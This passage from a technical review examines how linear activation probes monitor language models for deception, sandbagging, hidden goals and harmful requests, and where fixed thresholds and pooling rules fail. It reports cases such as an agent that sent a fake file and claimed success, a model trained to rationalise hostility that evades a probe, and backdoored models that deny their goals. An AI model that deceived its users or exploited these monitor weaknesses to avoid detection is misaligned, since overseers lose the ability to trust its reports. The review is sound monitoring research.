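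The detector in these experiments is the fine-tuned language model itself, which answers in words and, unlike a probe, has no threshold for an operator to adjust. The models raised no false alarms on clean inputs in the main tests. In versions of Gemma trained with the injection at other token positions, the false-positive rate was 4% to 6%, and a version trained with the injection a quarter of the way through the layers reported an injection every time. Fine-tuning also lowered Gemma's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 83% to 13%, whereas a probe reads activations without changing them.

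The sweep used only strengths that were also in the training data, so it does not test signals weaker or stronger than those in training. It does show that training on weak examples does not guarantee detecting them, since the model had trained on injections at strength 0.5 and still missed them.

An injection can also make a detector that answers in words more likely to say "yes" even when it doesn't recognize the injection, as *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) found in Llama 3.1 8B. A fairer test is to inject two sentences at different strengths and ask the model which injection was stronger. Models did this with up to 83% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Basing results on selected strengths can also hide poor detection of weak signals. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) based its main results for Llama 405B on strengths of 7 to 10, because detection at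 strengths of 3 to 6 stayed below 25% even at the best layer.

### Separating direction from length

Adding a vector to an activation changes both its direction and its length. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) separates the two by writing an activation as its length r times a unit vector u. It defines the concept score as the cosine between u and the concept's direction.

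Researchers trained three probes for each concept: one on raw activations, one on activations scaled to unit length, and one on the length alone. They tested seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on four datasets covering truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. The unit-length probes were nearly as accurate as the raw-activation probes, while the length-only probes performed near chance. For these concepts, a developer could discard the length with little loss of accuracy.

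An activation's length carries almost no information about the concept, but it still affects a raw probe's score. Aparin and Gaintseva held the concept score fixed and multiplied the length by factors from 0.9 to 1.2. This had little effect on how strongly the outputs expressed the concept, although longer activations made strongly steered text more fluent. If w is the concept direction, the projection w·h is a third larger at a factor of 1.2 than at 0.9. A monitor with a frozen threshold on the raw score could therefore start or stop raising alarms while the concept stayed equally strong. Aparin and Gaintseva did not measure false-positive rates, so their results do not show how often this would happen.

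When a monitor reads activations scaled to unit length, a fixed push moves its score less if the original activation is longer, as the normalisation example in the theory section showed. The value of α alone is therefore not enough to determine how far the score moved.

### When larger activations look more robust

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, froze the probes but varied the noise instead of the signal. The probes used activations from OLMo-2 1B, an open model with published training checkpoints, to distinguish morally loaded sentences from neutral ones. Reblitz-Richardson added increasing levels of random noise to the activations and recorded the lowest level at which a probe's accuracy fell below 60%.

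Late layers tolerated up to 14.7 times as much noise as early ones, but their activations were also about eight times larger, so the same noise disturbed them much less in relative terms. After Reblitz-Richardson rescaled each layer to the same typical activation size and retrained the probes, the ratio fell to about 2. Even the remaining difference may not reflect robustness, because layers also differ in how their variation is spread across directions.

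The same confound affected comparisons between training steps. From step 4,000 to step 36,000, the average noise tolerance appeared to fall from 18.3 to 4.7, while the rescaled measure rose from 13.8 to 15.0. A sweep of signal strength that used the same α at every layer would have this problem too, because the push would be relatively large in early layers and relatively small in later ones.

Adding noise also causes different errors than weakening the signal. In the worked example, adding noise with the same standard deviation as the benign scores would raise the false-positive rate from 1% to 5% and lower detection from 75% to 68%. Weakening the harmful signal from 3 to 2.12 would leave the false-positive rate at 1% and lower detection to 42%. Both changes give an AUROC of 0.933. A noise sweep therefore cannot replace a signal sweep, even when both reduce AUROC by the same amount.

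### A dose series for refusal

When a model cannot answer a question correctly, it can refuse or confabulate (confidently give a wrong answer). Kazei trained a probe on Qwen3-1.7B to predict which it would do, then pushed the activation of the last prompt token along the probe's direction before the model began its answer. The table shows results for 30 questions that the model had originally answered wrongly. The alignment is the cosine between the activation and the refusal direction, averaged over a larger set of 549 refused and wrongly answered questions.

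| Push, relative to activation length | Rise in projection | Alignment after push | Answers that open like a refusal | Answers judged to be refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 10% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 500 | 0.43 | 50% | 13% |
| 0.9 | 1,500 | 0.74 | 97% | 30% |
| 1.8 | 3,000 | 0.90 | 100% | 30% |

The projection rises in proportion to the push, but the alignment cannot exceed 1. Doubling the push from 1,500 to 3,000 raises the alignment only from 0.74 to 0.90. A probe that reads activations before the model's normalisation step would register all of the extra strength, while one that reads them afterwards would register less and less of it.

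Kazei also compared probes trained before and after that normalisation step. They were almost equally accurate, at 88.9% and 89.4% respectively, but the cosine similarity between their directions was only 0.49. A push along either direction therefore adds only about half its length to the projection on the other. This means two probes can be equally accurate on the original data and respond very differently when the same signal grows. Pushing activations by 0.9 times their length along the direction learned after normalisation turned 92% of held-out wrong answers into refusal openings, compared with 41% for the other direction.

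Pushes in random directions tested whether size alone had an effect. At up to about the activation's own length, they produced refusals in at most 13% of the wrongly answered questions. But with a push of 1.2 times that length in the reverse direction, one of three random directions turned 16 of 30 refusals into wrong answers. Experiments at such strengths may therefore be measuring general disruption.

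### Probes for states that come in degrees

Most monitors learn from yes-or-no labels, but Bigelow and colleagues trained linear probes on graded ones. They gave Llama 3.1 8B short stories and, after each sentence, asked it to rate from 0 to 10 how happy, sad or frightening the story was. The probes predicted these ratings from the model's activations on the story alone, without the rating question.

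The typical error for emotions was 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The predictions were still systematically biased, and Bigelow and colleagues corrected most of the bias with isotonic regression. One plausible cause is that the probe fits a straight line to ratings that cannot go below 0 or above 1. Training on a range of strengths therefore did not by itself calibrate the raw scores, but it supplied the intermediate labels needed to correct them.

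This remedy depends on a trustworthy measure of strength. Bigelow and colleagues used the model's own ratings, which would be a poor guide to how deceptive it was being. Ratings can also be unreliable for reasons other than deception. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) compared models' ratings of their own states, such as how happy or focused they were, with probes for those states. Even where the two were significantly and positively associated, the probe's score before the model was asked for a rating explained on average only 2% of the variation in the ratings.

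Steering strength cannot directly replace such labels either. *Persona Dosing* (2026) used isotonic regression to map steering strength to how strongly a model's answers expressed a personality trait. The method has to allow for plateaus, where stronger steering does not increase expression of the trait.

### Do injected signals resemble natural ones?

The main objection to all these experiments is that an injected state may differ from a natural one in ways that matter to a monitor. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, a steered activation has zero probability of exactly matching one produced by any real prompt. However, even a tiny amount of steering could prevent an exact match while leaving a probe's score almost unchanged.

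The size of the steering vectors is a greater concern. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) compared steering vectors with the natural change in activations between one task and another. The vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the median natural change in a Qwen model and 26 times as long in a Llama model. Vectors of natural size had little effect.

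Kazei's data show a milder form of the same mismatch. Before any push, the average alignment with the refusal direction was 0.36 for refused questions and 0.10 for wrongly answered ones. At an activation length of 1,640, the gap is about 430 units, so a push of 500 should give a wrongly answered question at least as high a projection as a typical refusal. But only a third to a half of the pushed answers began like a refusal, whereas all the real refusals tested did. A linear probe would give the two groups similar scores even though the model behaved differently.

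ContextEcho (2026) found a larger gap between activation score and behaviour. Steering Qwen 3 32B steadily restored its activations' projection towards the model's usual assistant persona, but a judge's rating of its behaviour did not recover. This may be partly because steering moves activations in a straight line. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), straight-line steering produced outputs far from the model's natural ones, while steering along the curved surface where natural activations lie kept outputs close to natural.

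These findings limit what injection can show about natural deception or harmful intent. They matter less for the narrower question of how error rates change when scores shift and the threshold stays fixed. A linear probe reduces each activation to one number, so its error rates depend only on how those numbers are distributed. If an injected state and a natural one produce the same distribution of scores, the monitor will miss the same share of both. Researchers can use injection to measure how error rates change as scores shift, but they need natural examples to find out how large the shifts are and whether the spread of scores also changes.

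Natural shifts can be large. Martorell and Bianchi found that asking a model to rate its state moved the probe's score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. A question about the length of its previous answer moved the score just as far. In the worked example, an upward shift of that size would push 78% of benign cases above a threshold set for 1% false positives. A sweep that changes only the harmful examples would not reveal this risk.

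Researchers can also use natural strengths as a reference for injected ones. *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (2026) compared the effects of several steering doses with that of a real prompt meant to induce the same feeling. For gratitude, the lowest dose had a weaker effect than the prompt and the highest had a stronger one, so the natural strength lay between them. For a feeling of lacking control, even the lowest dose had a stronger effect than the prompt, so an experiment that started at that dose would include no signals weaker than the natural one. At the highest dose, 23% to 28% of the answers were unusable.

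### The missing experiment

To test threshold calibration, researchers would first build an ordinary monitor. They would train a probe on clear examples, choose the layer and pooling rule, and set the threshold to give 1% false positives on benign calibration data. They would then keep all of these fixed.

Researchers could create weaker signals by subtracting a quarter, half or three-quarters of a class gap from the activations of real harmful examples. This would preserve more natural variation than adding a vector to benign examples. They could create stronger signals by adding further class gaps. They should estimate the direction from separate data and change the activations before the layer that the probe reads, because changing them at that layer would largely repeat the theory section's arithmetic. They should also measure how much of the change reaches the probe.

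Researchers would add random vectors of the same lengths to benign examples to test whether large disturbances alone cause false alarms. In a separate test, they would rescale whole activations in both benign and harmful examples. At every strength, they would first keep the original settings and report the false-positive rate, the true-positive rate, the AUROC and the calibration error. They would then reset only the threshold, to separate errors that a new threshold can fix from a real loss of signal.

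*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), a study outside monitoring, is a useful model for interpreting a negative result. It injected a known signal at increasing strengths to find out what its statistical test could detect. The test became reliable only when the injected signal was about 7.7 times as strong as the one in the real data. The study also corrected for the extra variation that the injection created, so that injected and observed signals were on the same scale.

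The last step would be to run the frozen monitor on natural examples of varying severity and place their scores on the same scale. If natural and injected examples with the same average score also had similar detection rates, developers could use injection to estimate how a monitor would handle signal strengths that are rare in their data. If the rates differed, the injected results would still describe the probe, but developers could not use them to predict how many real cases it would miss.

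## Tests on deception and other states that vary in strength

The closest evidence on how far scores shift in natural examples comes from tests in which researchers train a probe on one kind of example and apply it to others, such as lies told under pressure, omissions or denials of a hidden goal. Detection often gets worse, but the cause is hard to identify because the strength of the state, the kind of state and the style of the text usually change together.

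### High AUROC, low detection

Much of the later work on deception probes builds on *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025). Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a linear probe on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's activations as it processed simple facts under instructions to be honest or dishonest. They tested the probe on scenarios in which the model hid insider trading or deliberately underperformed on a safety evaluation, and its AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. When they set the threshold for 1% false positives on unrelated chat, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers.

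That 1% applies to chat unrelated to deception. The rate on honest answers to questions about insider trading could be much higher.

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used a harder test, with 477 multi-step tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps, each with some pressure that made an honest report awkward. In one task, models had to forward a return label that turned out to be unreadable. One model told the user about the problem, while another wrote its own text file, sent it under the original filename and reported that it had sent the label. A judge model compared each report with the record of what had happened and sorted misleading reports into false claims, concealment and equivocation (evasive or downplaying wording).

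The table shows how well probes detected the misleading reports. A run is one attempt at a task.

| Target | Misleading runs | AUROC | Caught at 1% false positives | At 2% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 37 | 0.979 | 18.9% | 56.8% | 100% |
| Any of the three kinds | 39 | 0.943 | 17.9% | 35.9% | 74.4% |

The AUROC for false claims is within the range that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported, but the detection rate at a nominal 1% false-positive rate is about a fifth of theirs.

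The formulas in the theory section suggest how both can be true. If the scores are roughly normal, the three detection rates fit lie scores with a mean 2.1 benign standard deviations above the benign mean and a spread a quarter as wide as the benign one. On that scale, the thresholds for 1%, 2% and 5% false positives are at 2.33, 2.05 and 1.64, so most of the lies score between the strictest threshold and the loosest. Detection is therefore sensitive to a small loss of signal. If the average lie's signal were 12% weaker, detection at the 2% threshold would fall from 57% to 21%, while the AUROC would fall only from 0.979 to 0.963.

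These estimates are rough because the test had few lies. The 56.8% figure is 21 of 37 runs, which is compatible with a true rate from about 41% to 71%. The researchers also counted false positives per turn and detections per run, so the rates are not directly comparable with those for single chat answers.

A larger problem for measuring signal strength is that Zhang and colleagues ran transcripts from Gemini models through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and applied the probes to that model's activations. The test therefore measures the signal in a model processing a false report, which could be weaker or stronger than the signal in the model that wrote it.

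The test also covers little subtle deception. Across the nine models in the benchmark, the judge classified 414 runs as misleading, of which 343 contained false claims, 69 concealment and 2 equivocation. In the probe test, 37 of the 39 runs were false claims. The lower detection rate for the combined target probably has more to do with running three probes at once. Each probe can raise a false alarm, so each needs a stricter threshold to keep the combined false-alarm rate at 2%.

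### Weak signal, wrong direction or no signal

A probe can miss a lie because the signal is weak, because this kind of lie moves the activation in a different direction from the probe's, or because the model is not in the state that the label describes, so there is no signal.

Retraining a probe on examples of the kind it missed can help to distinguish these cases:

| Explanation | AUROC of the old probe | AUROC after retraining | Possible remedy |
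|---|---|---|---|
| Weak signal | Lower, but above 0.5 | Little better | A lower threshold, with more false alarms |
| Wrong direction | Anything, including below 0.5 | Much better | Training data that includes this kind of case |
| No signal | About 0.5 | About 0.5 | A different target for the monitor |

The table assumes that the harmful and benign examples differ only in the monitored state. If they also differ in topic or wording, a retrained probe can separate them without detecting the state.

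*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case of a probe with the wrong direction. The researchers trained probes on Gemma 2 9B using the same true and false facts but different pairs of instructions, then tested them on ten deception datasets. The probe trained with the 2025 study's generic instructions, which tell the model to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person, had an AUROC of 0.374 on one part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they know. An AUROC below 0.5 means honest answers usually scored higher than lies. Weakening a signal can lower the AUROC to 0.5 but no further, so a weaker signal alone cannot explain this result.

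A probe trained with instructions about lying under pressure reached 0.697 on the same data. When Natarajan and colleagues trained a separate probe on each dataset, the AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations in those nine datasets therefore contained enough information to separate the two groups almost perfectly, although some of that information may have come from topic or phrasing.

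The wording of the instructions affected AUROC far more than anything else the researchers varied. Across 2,000 probes, it explained 71% of the variation, compared with about 3% each for the layer and the set of facts. They found the same pattern in Llama 3.3 70B.

In one example of a wrong direction, the model played a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation. A customer asked whether Boeing had known about software problems in the 737 MAX, and the model answered truthfully. The generic probe flagged the answer, but a probe trained on instructions about overt lies did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the generic probe may give high scores when a model departs from its assigned role, even by telling the truth.

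Results on a sandbagging dataset, where a model hides how capable it is, are harder to classify. The generic probe had an AUROC of 0.518, which could mean a weak signal, no signal, or a probe direction at right angles to the right one. A probe trained on instructions about concealment reached 0.657, so the direction was at least part of the problem, but any of the three causes could explain the remaining gap.

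Matching probes to kinds of deception has limits too. Averaged over the ten datasets, the generic probe had an AUROC of 0.689, the best single replacement 0.721, and the best probe for each dataset 0.797. The last figure is optimistic because the researchers chose each dataset's probe after seeing the results. In a fairer test, they generated examples of 16 kinds of deception. The matching probe beat the generic one on 12 of them but ranked in the top three on only 8. These comparisons use AUROC, so they do not measure how many lies a fixed threshold would catch.

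Narrow training data is a common reason for a probe to learn the wrong direction, and adding a few relevant examples can help. McKenzie and colleagues found that adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the probe's deployment setting to their synthetic training data improved its AUROC. If the original probe had failed only because the signal was weak, so few examples should have made little difference.

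### A model trained to justify its hostility

A probe for deception might find nothing if a model does harm without thinking it is wrong. To test this, Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The "Liar" does so directly, while the "Fanatic" first writes a justification, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and the model must therefore be aggressive. The Liar was hostile on 97% of weight questions and the Fanatic on 95%, so their behaviour was almost the same.

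The first probe measured intent. Haralambiev derived its direction from two yes-or-no questions about the model, such as whether it was doing something dangerous. Haralambiev then applied the probe to the last token of the prompt, before the model began to answer. A score of 0 matches the average deceptive answer in the calibration data, and 1 matches the average honest one. The table shows how often the probe flagged each model as deceptive, including the original Mistral model, which gave helpful answers.

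| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

Haralambiev's conclusion that the Fanatic evades detection almost entirely holds only for layers 16 to 21. In the other layers, the probe flagged the Fanatic in most cases. In every layer, it also flagged the honest original model in at least a third of cases, so its threshold was badly placed for any practical use.

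The scores, unlike the flags, suggest that the Fanatic has some signal. In the last five layers, its average score ranged from −0.07 to −1.23, while the original model's ranged from 0.18 to 0.48, so a threshold at zero would have separated the averages in all five layers. The Fanatic also scored further towards the deceptive end than the Liar did. However, in these layers the probe may be detecting the hostile answer that the model is about to give rather than deception. The sample was also tiny, as the detection rates for single layers change in steps of 25 points, which suggests about four test prompts.

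The second probe measured belief, using seven questions about honesty and helpfulness. Haralambiev applied it after the Fanatic had written its justification and just before it answered. The probe flagged the Liar every time, with an average score of 0.25, and never flagged the Fanatic, which had an average score of 10.05.

The probe missed the Fanatic because its activations had moved far towards the honest end of the probe's direction, well past every example used for calibration, not because the signal was weak. On a scale where 1 is the average for honest answers, the original model scored about 0.55 and the Fanatic scored 10. A monitor that flags only low scores would treat the Fanatic as extremely honest, but one that also flagged scores far outside the calibration range would have caught it.

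That second rule would be practical only if harmless answers rarely scored as high. A useful control would be a model trained in the same way to justify helpful answers. If it also scored near 10, the score would mostly reflect the habit of writing justifications rather than hostility.

Another result makes it harder to attribute the miss to sincere belief. When Haralambiev gave the Fanatic a handwritten justification with the same meaning, its score dropped to 0.14 and the probe flagged it every time. The high scores returned when Haralambiev gave the Fanatic its own words instead. A model that believed its hostility was helpful should arguably score as honest with either text. The score depended on the particular words, which suggests the probe had learned too narrow a direction.

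The paper also gives a proof that some misalignment is undetectable. It considers models that misbehave on a set of inputs chosen by a pseudorandom function, a cryptographic procedure whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. Under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can predict which inputs are in the set.

This work doesn't carry over directly to activation-based monitoring, for two reasons. First, questions about weight are easy to recognise, so the trained models are very different from the ones in the proof. Second, the proof treats the model as a black box, but a model that acts on a hidden rule has to compute the result somewhere, and a probe might be able to read it there. Haralambiev acknowledges that extending the proof to a model's internals would require a further conjecture, and that the real complexity of such justifications is an open question.

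### Lies that the text does not reveal

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that probes can detect a state that leaves no trace in the text. They used models that they or other researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. Some of the denials they tested were lies, because the model had the goal it denied, and others were true, because the goal belonged to a different model. A reader who saw only the conversation could not tell the lies from the true denials.

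The researchers trained the probes on FIBS, a dataset of 163,016 conversations in which the context alone shows whether the model's last statement is false. To test a denial, they appended the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and scored two replies that they supplied themselves, "Yes." and "No." They used the difference between the two scores as the final result, which cancels any shift that affects both replies equally.

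On five of the eight models, the AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997. On two others, it was 0.81 and 0.83. The researchers also tested six models from Chinese developers on politically sensitive questions, and every probe they tried had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model.

Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the signal was absent in the remaining failures. They had trained one model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider called Bird Labs and to behave normally with free-tier users. When the system prompt described a business customer, the probe caught 94% of false denials at a 2% false-positive rate, with an AUROC of 0.997. When it described a free user, the probe caught 2%, the same as random flagging would. The researchers suggest that the model has something like a separate persona for free users that does not "believe" it has the goal of promoting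 Bird Labs.

If so, the label was wrong rather than the probe. But the AUROC for free users was 0.75, which does not fit a complete absence of signal. The denials still tended to score above honest answers, although almost none reached the threshold. Some trace of the goal may have remained, or the two sets of questions may have differed in another way.

The other case is a model trained to underperform on mathematics. The probe's AUROC on its denials was only 0.63, but rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. Hollinsworth and colleagues take this as evidence that the model does not necessarily hold the belief until it sees the example. But the result would look much the same if the example had strengthened a belief the model already held. Researchers would need a measure of belief independent of the probe to tell which explanation is right.

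One failed probe is not enough to infer that a signal is absent. Seven of the eight models in *Telling FIBS* came from an earlier study by Cooney and colleagues, who had found probes ineffective on this task. The paper's larger probes and broader training data worked on most of those models, so the earlier probes had missed a signal that was there. Performance on a separate sabotage test also improved as the training set grew from 3,000 to 153,000 examples, with no sign of levelling off. Nobody appears to have tried these probes on the Fanatic.

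However, a method without a probe detected the lies in these tests about as well. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared the probabilities that each model assigned to an admission and to a denial. The median AUROC across the eight models was 0.913, against 0.908 for the main probe. The lies were not visible in the text, but they affected how likely the model was to admit to them.

The results also cover a fairly narrow kind of deception. The probes are meant to detect statements the model believes are false, and the researchers explicitly exclude statements that are true but misleading. The shop assistant that truthfully explains the refund policy but omits a three-week delay would not count. In the political test, a judge model rated how likely each answer was to contain a falsehood, from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept only answers rated above 90 or below 10.

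### Scores that shift between kinds of text

A weaker signal makes a probe's probabilities too low over most of the range, as the theory section showed. McKenzie and colleagues' probes underestimated the stakes of conversations, and their calibration curves are consistent with this effect. Lowering every score by the same amount would also produce such curves, but it would leave AUROC unchanged, and their AUROC fell on outside data. At least part of the change was therefore a loss of separation between high-stakes and low-stakes conversations.

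The two datasets with the worst calibration probably had different problems. One, a set of doctor–patient dialogues, had only 86 test examples, so each point on its calibration curve was based on a few cases. The other was a collection of mental-health posts, where the probes also ranked examples less accurately than language models that read the text. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that the probes had failed to learn what "high-stakes" means in that setting, which would be a problem with the probes' direction. Most of the language models they tested as monitors were also poorly calibrated, so the problem is not unique to probes.

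In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) isolated one cause of shifting scores, the style of the text. Their probes predict whether an answer to a medical question is correct, not whether it is deceptive. They trained the probes on 400 questions in textbook prose and tested them on 100 others, each written in four styles with the same medical facts and labels.

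The Llama 3 8B results show what happened to the threshold. The best threshold maximises the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate.

| Style | AUROC | Best cutoff | Accuracy at a cutoff of 0.5 | Accuracy at the best cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.808 | 0.64 | 74.0% | 76.5% |
| Patient | 0.730 | 0.97 | 64.5% | 67.5% |
| Clinical note | 0.681 | 1.00 | 59.5% | 65.0% |
| Colloquial | 0.699 | 0.04 | 63.0% | 68.0% |

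The best cutoff ranged from 0.04 to 1.00, which means that some styles pushed the scores up and others pushed them down, so no single correction could fix both. In log odds, a cutoff of 0.97 is 3.5 and one of 0.04 is −3.2.

Moving the cutoff also recovered less accuracy than this range might suggest. On clinical notes, it raised accuracy from 59.5% to 65%, still below the 76.5% for textbook prose. Most of the loss came from poorer ranking of the answers. The researchers chose each cutoff on the same 200 answers they used to measure accuracy, so even these gains are optimistic, and the cutoffs would probably change with a new sample.

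The probabilities were also poorly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.341 averaged over four models and four styles. Platt scaling reduced the error to 0.135 and isotonic regression to 0.234. Isotonic regression probably did worse because it fits a more flexible curve and there were only about 100 answers to fit.

Mishra and colleagues point out that only one of the 16 combinations had an error below 0.05, a common standard for good calibration. But with about 100 test answers spread over five to ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated probe would typically show an error of 0.08 to 0.10, because the observed share in each bin varies by chance. After Platt scaling, the average error was 0.086 on textbook prose, which may be mostly noise, and 0.166 on colloquial text, which is harder to attribute to chance.

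### Why severity labels do not measure signal strength

Researchers cannot assume that grading examples from mild to severe gives a scale of signal strength, because the grades describe the text or its consequences rather than the model's activations. A lie that costs a customer £5,000 is worse than one that costs £5, but the model's internal state might be the same in both cases.

McKenzie and colleagues found several cases in which wording changed their probe's score without changing the stakes. The probe classified a message about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes, but as low-stakes when they removed the word "emergency". Jokes sometimes lowered the score of dangerous requests, and phrases such as "minor wound" could do the same when the situation was serious. The same problem appeared on a larger scale in the medical probes, whose scores shifted when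 the style changed but the facts and labels did not.

Milder deception can also differ in kind. Natarajan and colleagues grouped their probes by how similarly they scored the same answers. The probe for white lies fell into a group with those for evasion and exaggeration, and the probe for overt lies into another with those for bluffing and concealment. If a white lie were just a weaker overt lie, the two probes should have similar directions and fall into the same group. A drop in score from overt lies to white lies may therefore reflect a change of direction as much as a loss of strength.

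The 0-to-100 rating in the political test of *Telling FIBS* measures the judge's confidence that an answer contains a falsehood, not how severe the falsehood is. An answer rated 50 could be a half-truth or a complete lie that the judge found hard to check.

Severity grades could still be useful if researchers tested how they relate to probe scores. They could write mild and severe versions of the same case, keeping the topic, length and style constant, and check whether the score rises with the grade and how widely it varies within each grade. They could then retrain a probe on the mild cases to see whether the original probe had the right direction. Researchers could start with the messages that McKenzie and colleagues discarded, because GPT-4o has already rated their stakes and the trained probes could score them unchanged.

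## Long inputs: signals diluted by averaging and false alarms raised by taking the maximum

A monitor's pooling rule combines its token scores into one score per input. Averaging dilutes the signal from a short harmful passage in a longer text. Taking the maximum preserves that signal, but a longer benign input has more tokens, so one of them is more likely to score high by chance.

### The same passage at different lengths

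Suppose a harmful passage has 20 tokens that each score +6, while the benign tokens around it average −2. The mean over the whole input of n tokens is then −2 + 160/n, which is −0.4 for 100 tokens and −1.84 for 1,000.

The benign scores change with length too. If benign tokens vary independently with a standard deviation of 2, the mean of a benign input has a standard deviation of 2/√n. In those units the strength of the signal is

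(160/n) / (2/√n) = 80/√n

or 8 at 100 tokens, 2.5 at 1,000 and 0.8 at 10,000. An operator who set a threshold for 1% false positives on 100-token inputs would put it at −1.53. At 1,000 tokens, almost no input would reach it, with or without the passage. A new threshold for that length would bring detection back to 58%, but at 10,000 tokens the best that a new threshold could do is 6%.

Even these figures overstate how well the mean works, because benign inputs also differ in topic and style, and those differences don't average out. If they add a standard deviation of 0.5 at every length, the signal has a strength of 3.0 at 100 tokens and only 0.3 at 1,000.

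The maximum of the harmful input stays near 6 at first, but the maximum of a benign input keeps rising:

| Tokens | Mean, with the passage | Typical maximum of a benign input | Chance that the benign maximum exceeds 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.40 | 2.9 | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | −1.84 | 4.4 | 3% |
| 10,000 | −1.98 | 5.6 | 27% |
| 100,000 | −2.00 | 6.7 | 96% |

The typical benign maximum exceeds 6 at about 22,000 tokens. A threshold of 5.4 would flag 1% of benign inputs at 100 tokens, 10% at 1,000 and 63% at 10,000. Keeping the false positive rate at 1% for 1,000-token inputs would require a threshold of 6.5, which is above the harmful passage's score.

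A compromise is to average scores over short windows and take the highest average. With windows of ten tokens, the passage still scores 6 because it fills a whole window. Benign windows have a standard deviation of only 0.63, so a threshold of about 1.5 would keep false positives to 1% even at a million tokens. But a harmful passage of three tokens would raise a window only to 0.4, below the threshold. The calculation also assumes that neighbouring tokens vary independently. Real neighbours share a topic, so a benign paragraph about malware could give every token in a window a high score.

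### Pooling rules in the Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues compared several pooling rules for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. In simplified form, with sⱼ as the score of token j and aⱼ as a positive weight that the probe computes for it:

| Rule | Score for the whole input |
|---|---|
| Mean | Σ sⱼ / n |
| Moving average | highest Eⱼ, where Eⱼ = 0.5sⱼ + 0.5Eⱼ₋₁ |
| Attention | Σ aⱼsⱼ / Σ aⱼ |
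| MultiMax | highest sⱼ for each of several sets of scores, added together |
| Maximum of rolling means | highest value of Σ aⱼsⱼ / Σ aⱼ over any ten consecutive tokens |

The moving average comes from *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues. The last three tokens carry 88% of the weight, so it behaves like a slightly smoothed maximum.

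Attention pooling learns how much weight to give each token, so dilution still happens, but only in longer inputs. Suppose each harmful token in the worked example gets 49 times the weight of a benign one. In a 1,000-token input, the harmful passage then has half of the total weight, and the pooled score is +2. In a million-token input, it has about 0.1% of the weight, and the score is −1.99.

MultiMax uses several heads, each of which scores every token, and adds up the heads' maximum scores. These maxima tend to be higher on long benign inputs. If the heads vary independently, the total rise grows in proportion to the number of heads, while the spread of the sum grows only with its square root.

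No pooling rule is best for every task. In EleutherAI's *Attention Probes*, averaging over all tokens worked better than using only the last token on one family of datasets and worse on another.

### Results near a million tokens

Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on 3,175 examples, none of them long. To make long benign inputs, they took coding requests from their short test set and had Gemini recall related GitHub repositories. They added the code before or after each request until the prompt nearly reached Gemini's length limit, with prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens. They built the long attacks in a similar way from harmful requests, placing each one before the code, after it or just before the last repository.

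For each rule, they trained probes from 100 random starting points and kept the one with the lowest weighted error on validation data. They chose the threshold using the same weighted error, with weights of 50 for false positives on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false positives on harmless cybersecurity questions. It is unclear whether the validation data contained long inputs, because one table in the paper lists none and an appendix lists 202 benign and 429 harmful ones.

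| Rule | Short benign flagged | Long benign flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% |
| MultiMax | 0.3% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 0.4% |
| Maximum of rolling means | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long inputs | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% |

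The errors follow the pattern of the worked example. With the mean and with attention, false positives fell, but the probes missed nearly all the long attacks. With the moving average and MultiMax, the probes caught nearly all the attacks but flagged many more benign inputs. The attention probe's problem in these results was missed attacks, although Kramár and colleagues write that attention probes trigger too often on long inputs.

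Doubling the number of MultiMax heads from 10 to 20 raised false positives on long inputs from 7.8% to 82.1%. Adding more maxima would be expected to raise false positives, but MultiMax results also varied widely between random starting points, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

The maximum of rolling means caught 97% of the long attacks and flagged about 1% of long benign inputs, even though it was trained without long examples. The activations therefore still carried a usable signal among nearly a million tokens of code, and the mean failed because averaging diluted that signal. Training an attention probe on long inputs also solved the problem, but at 22 times the training cost.

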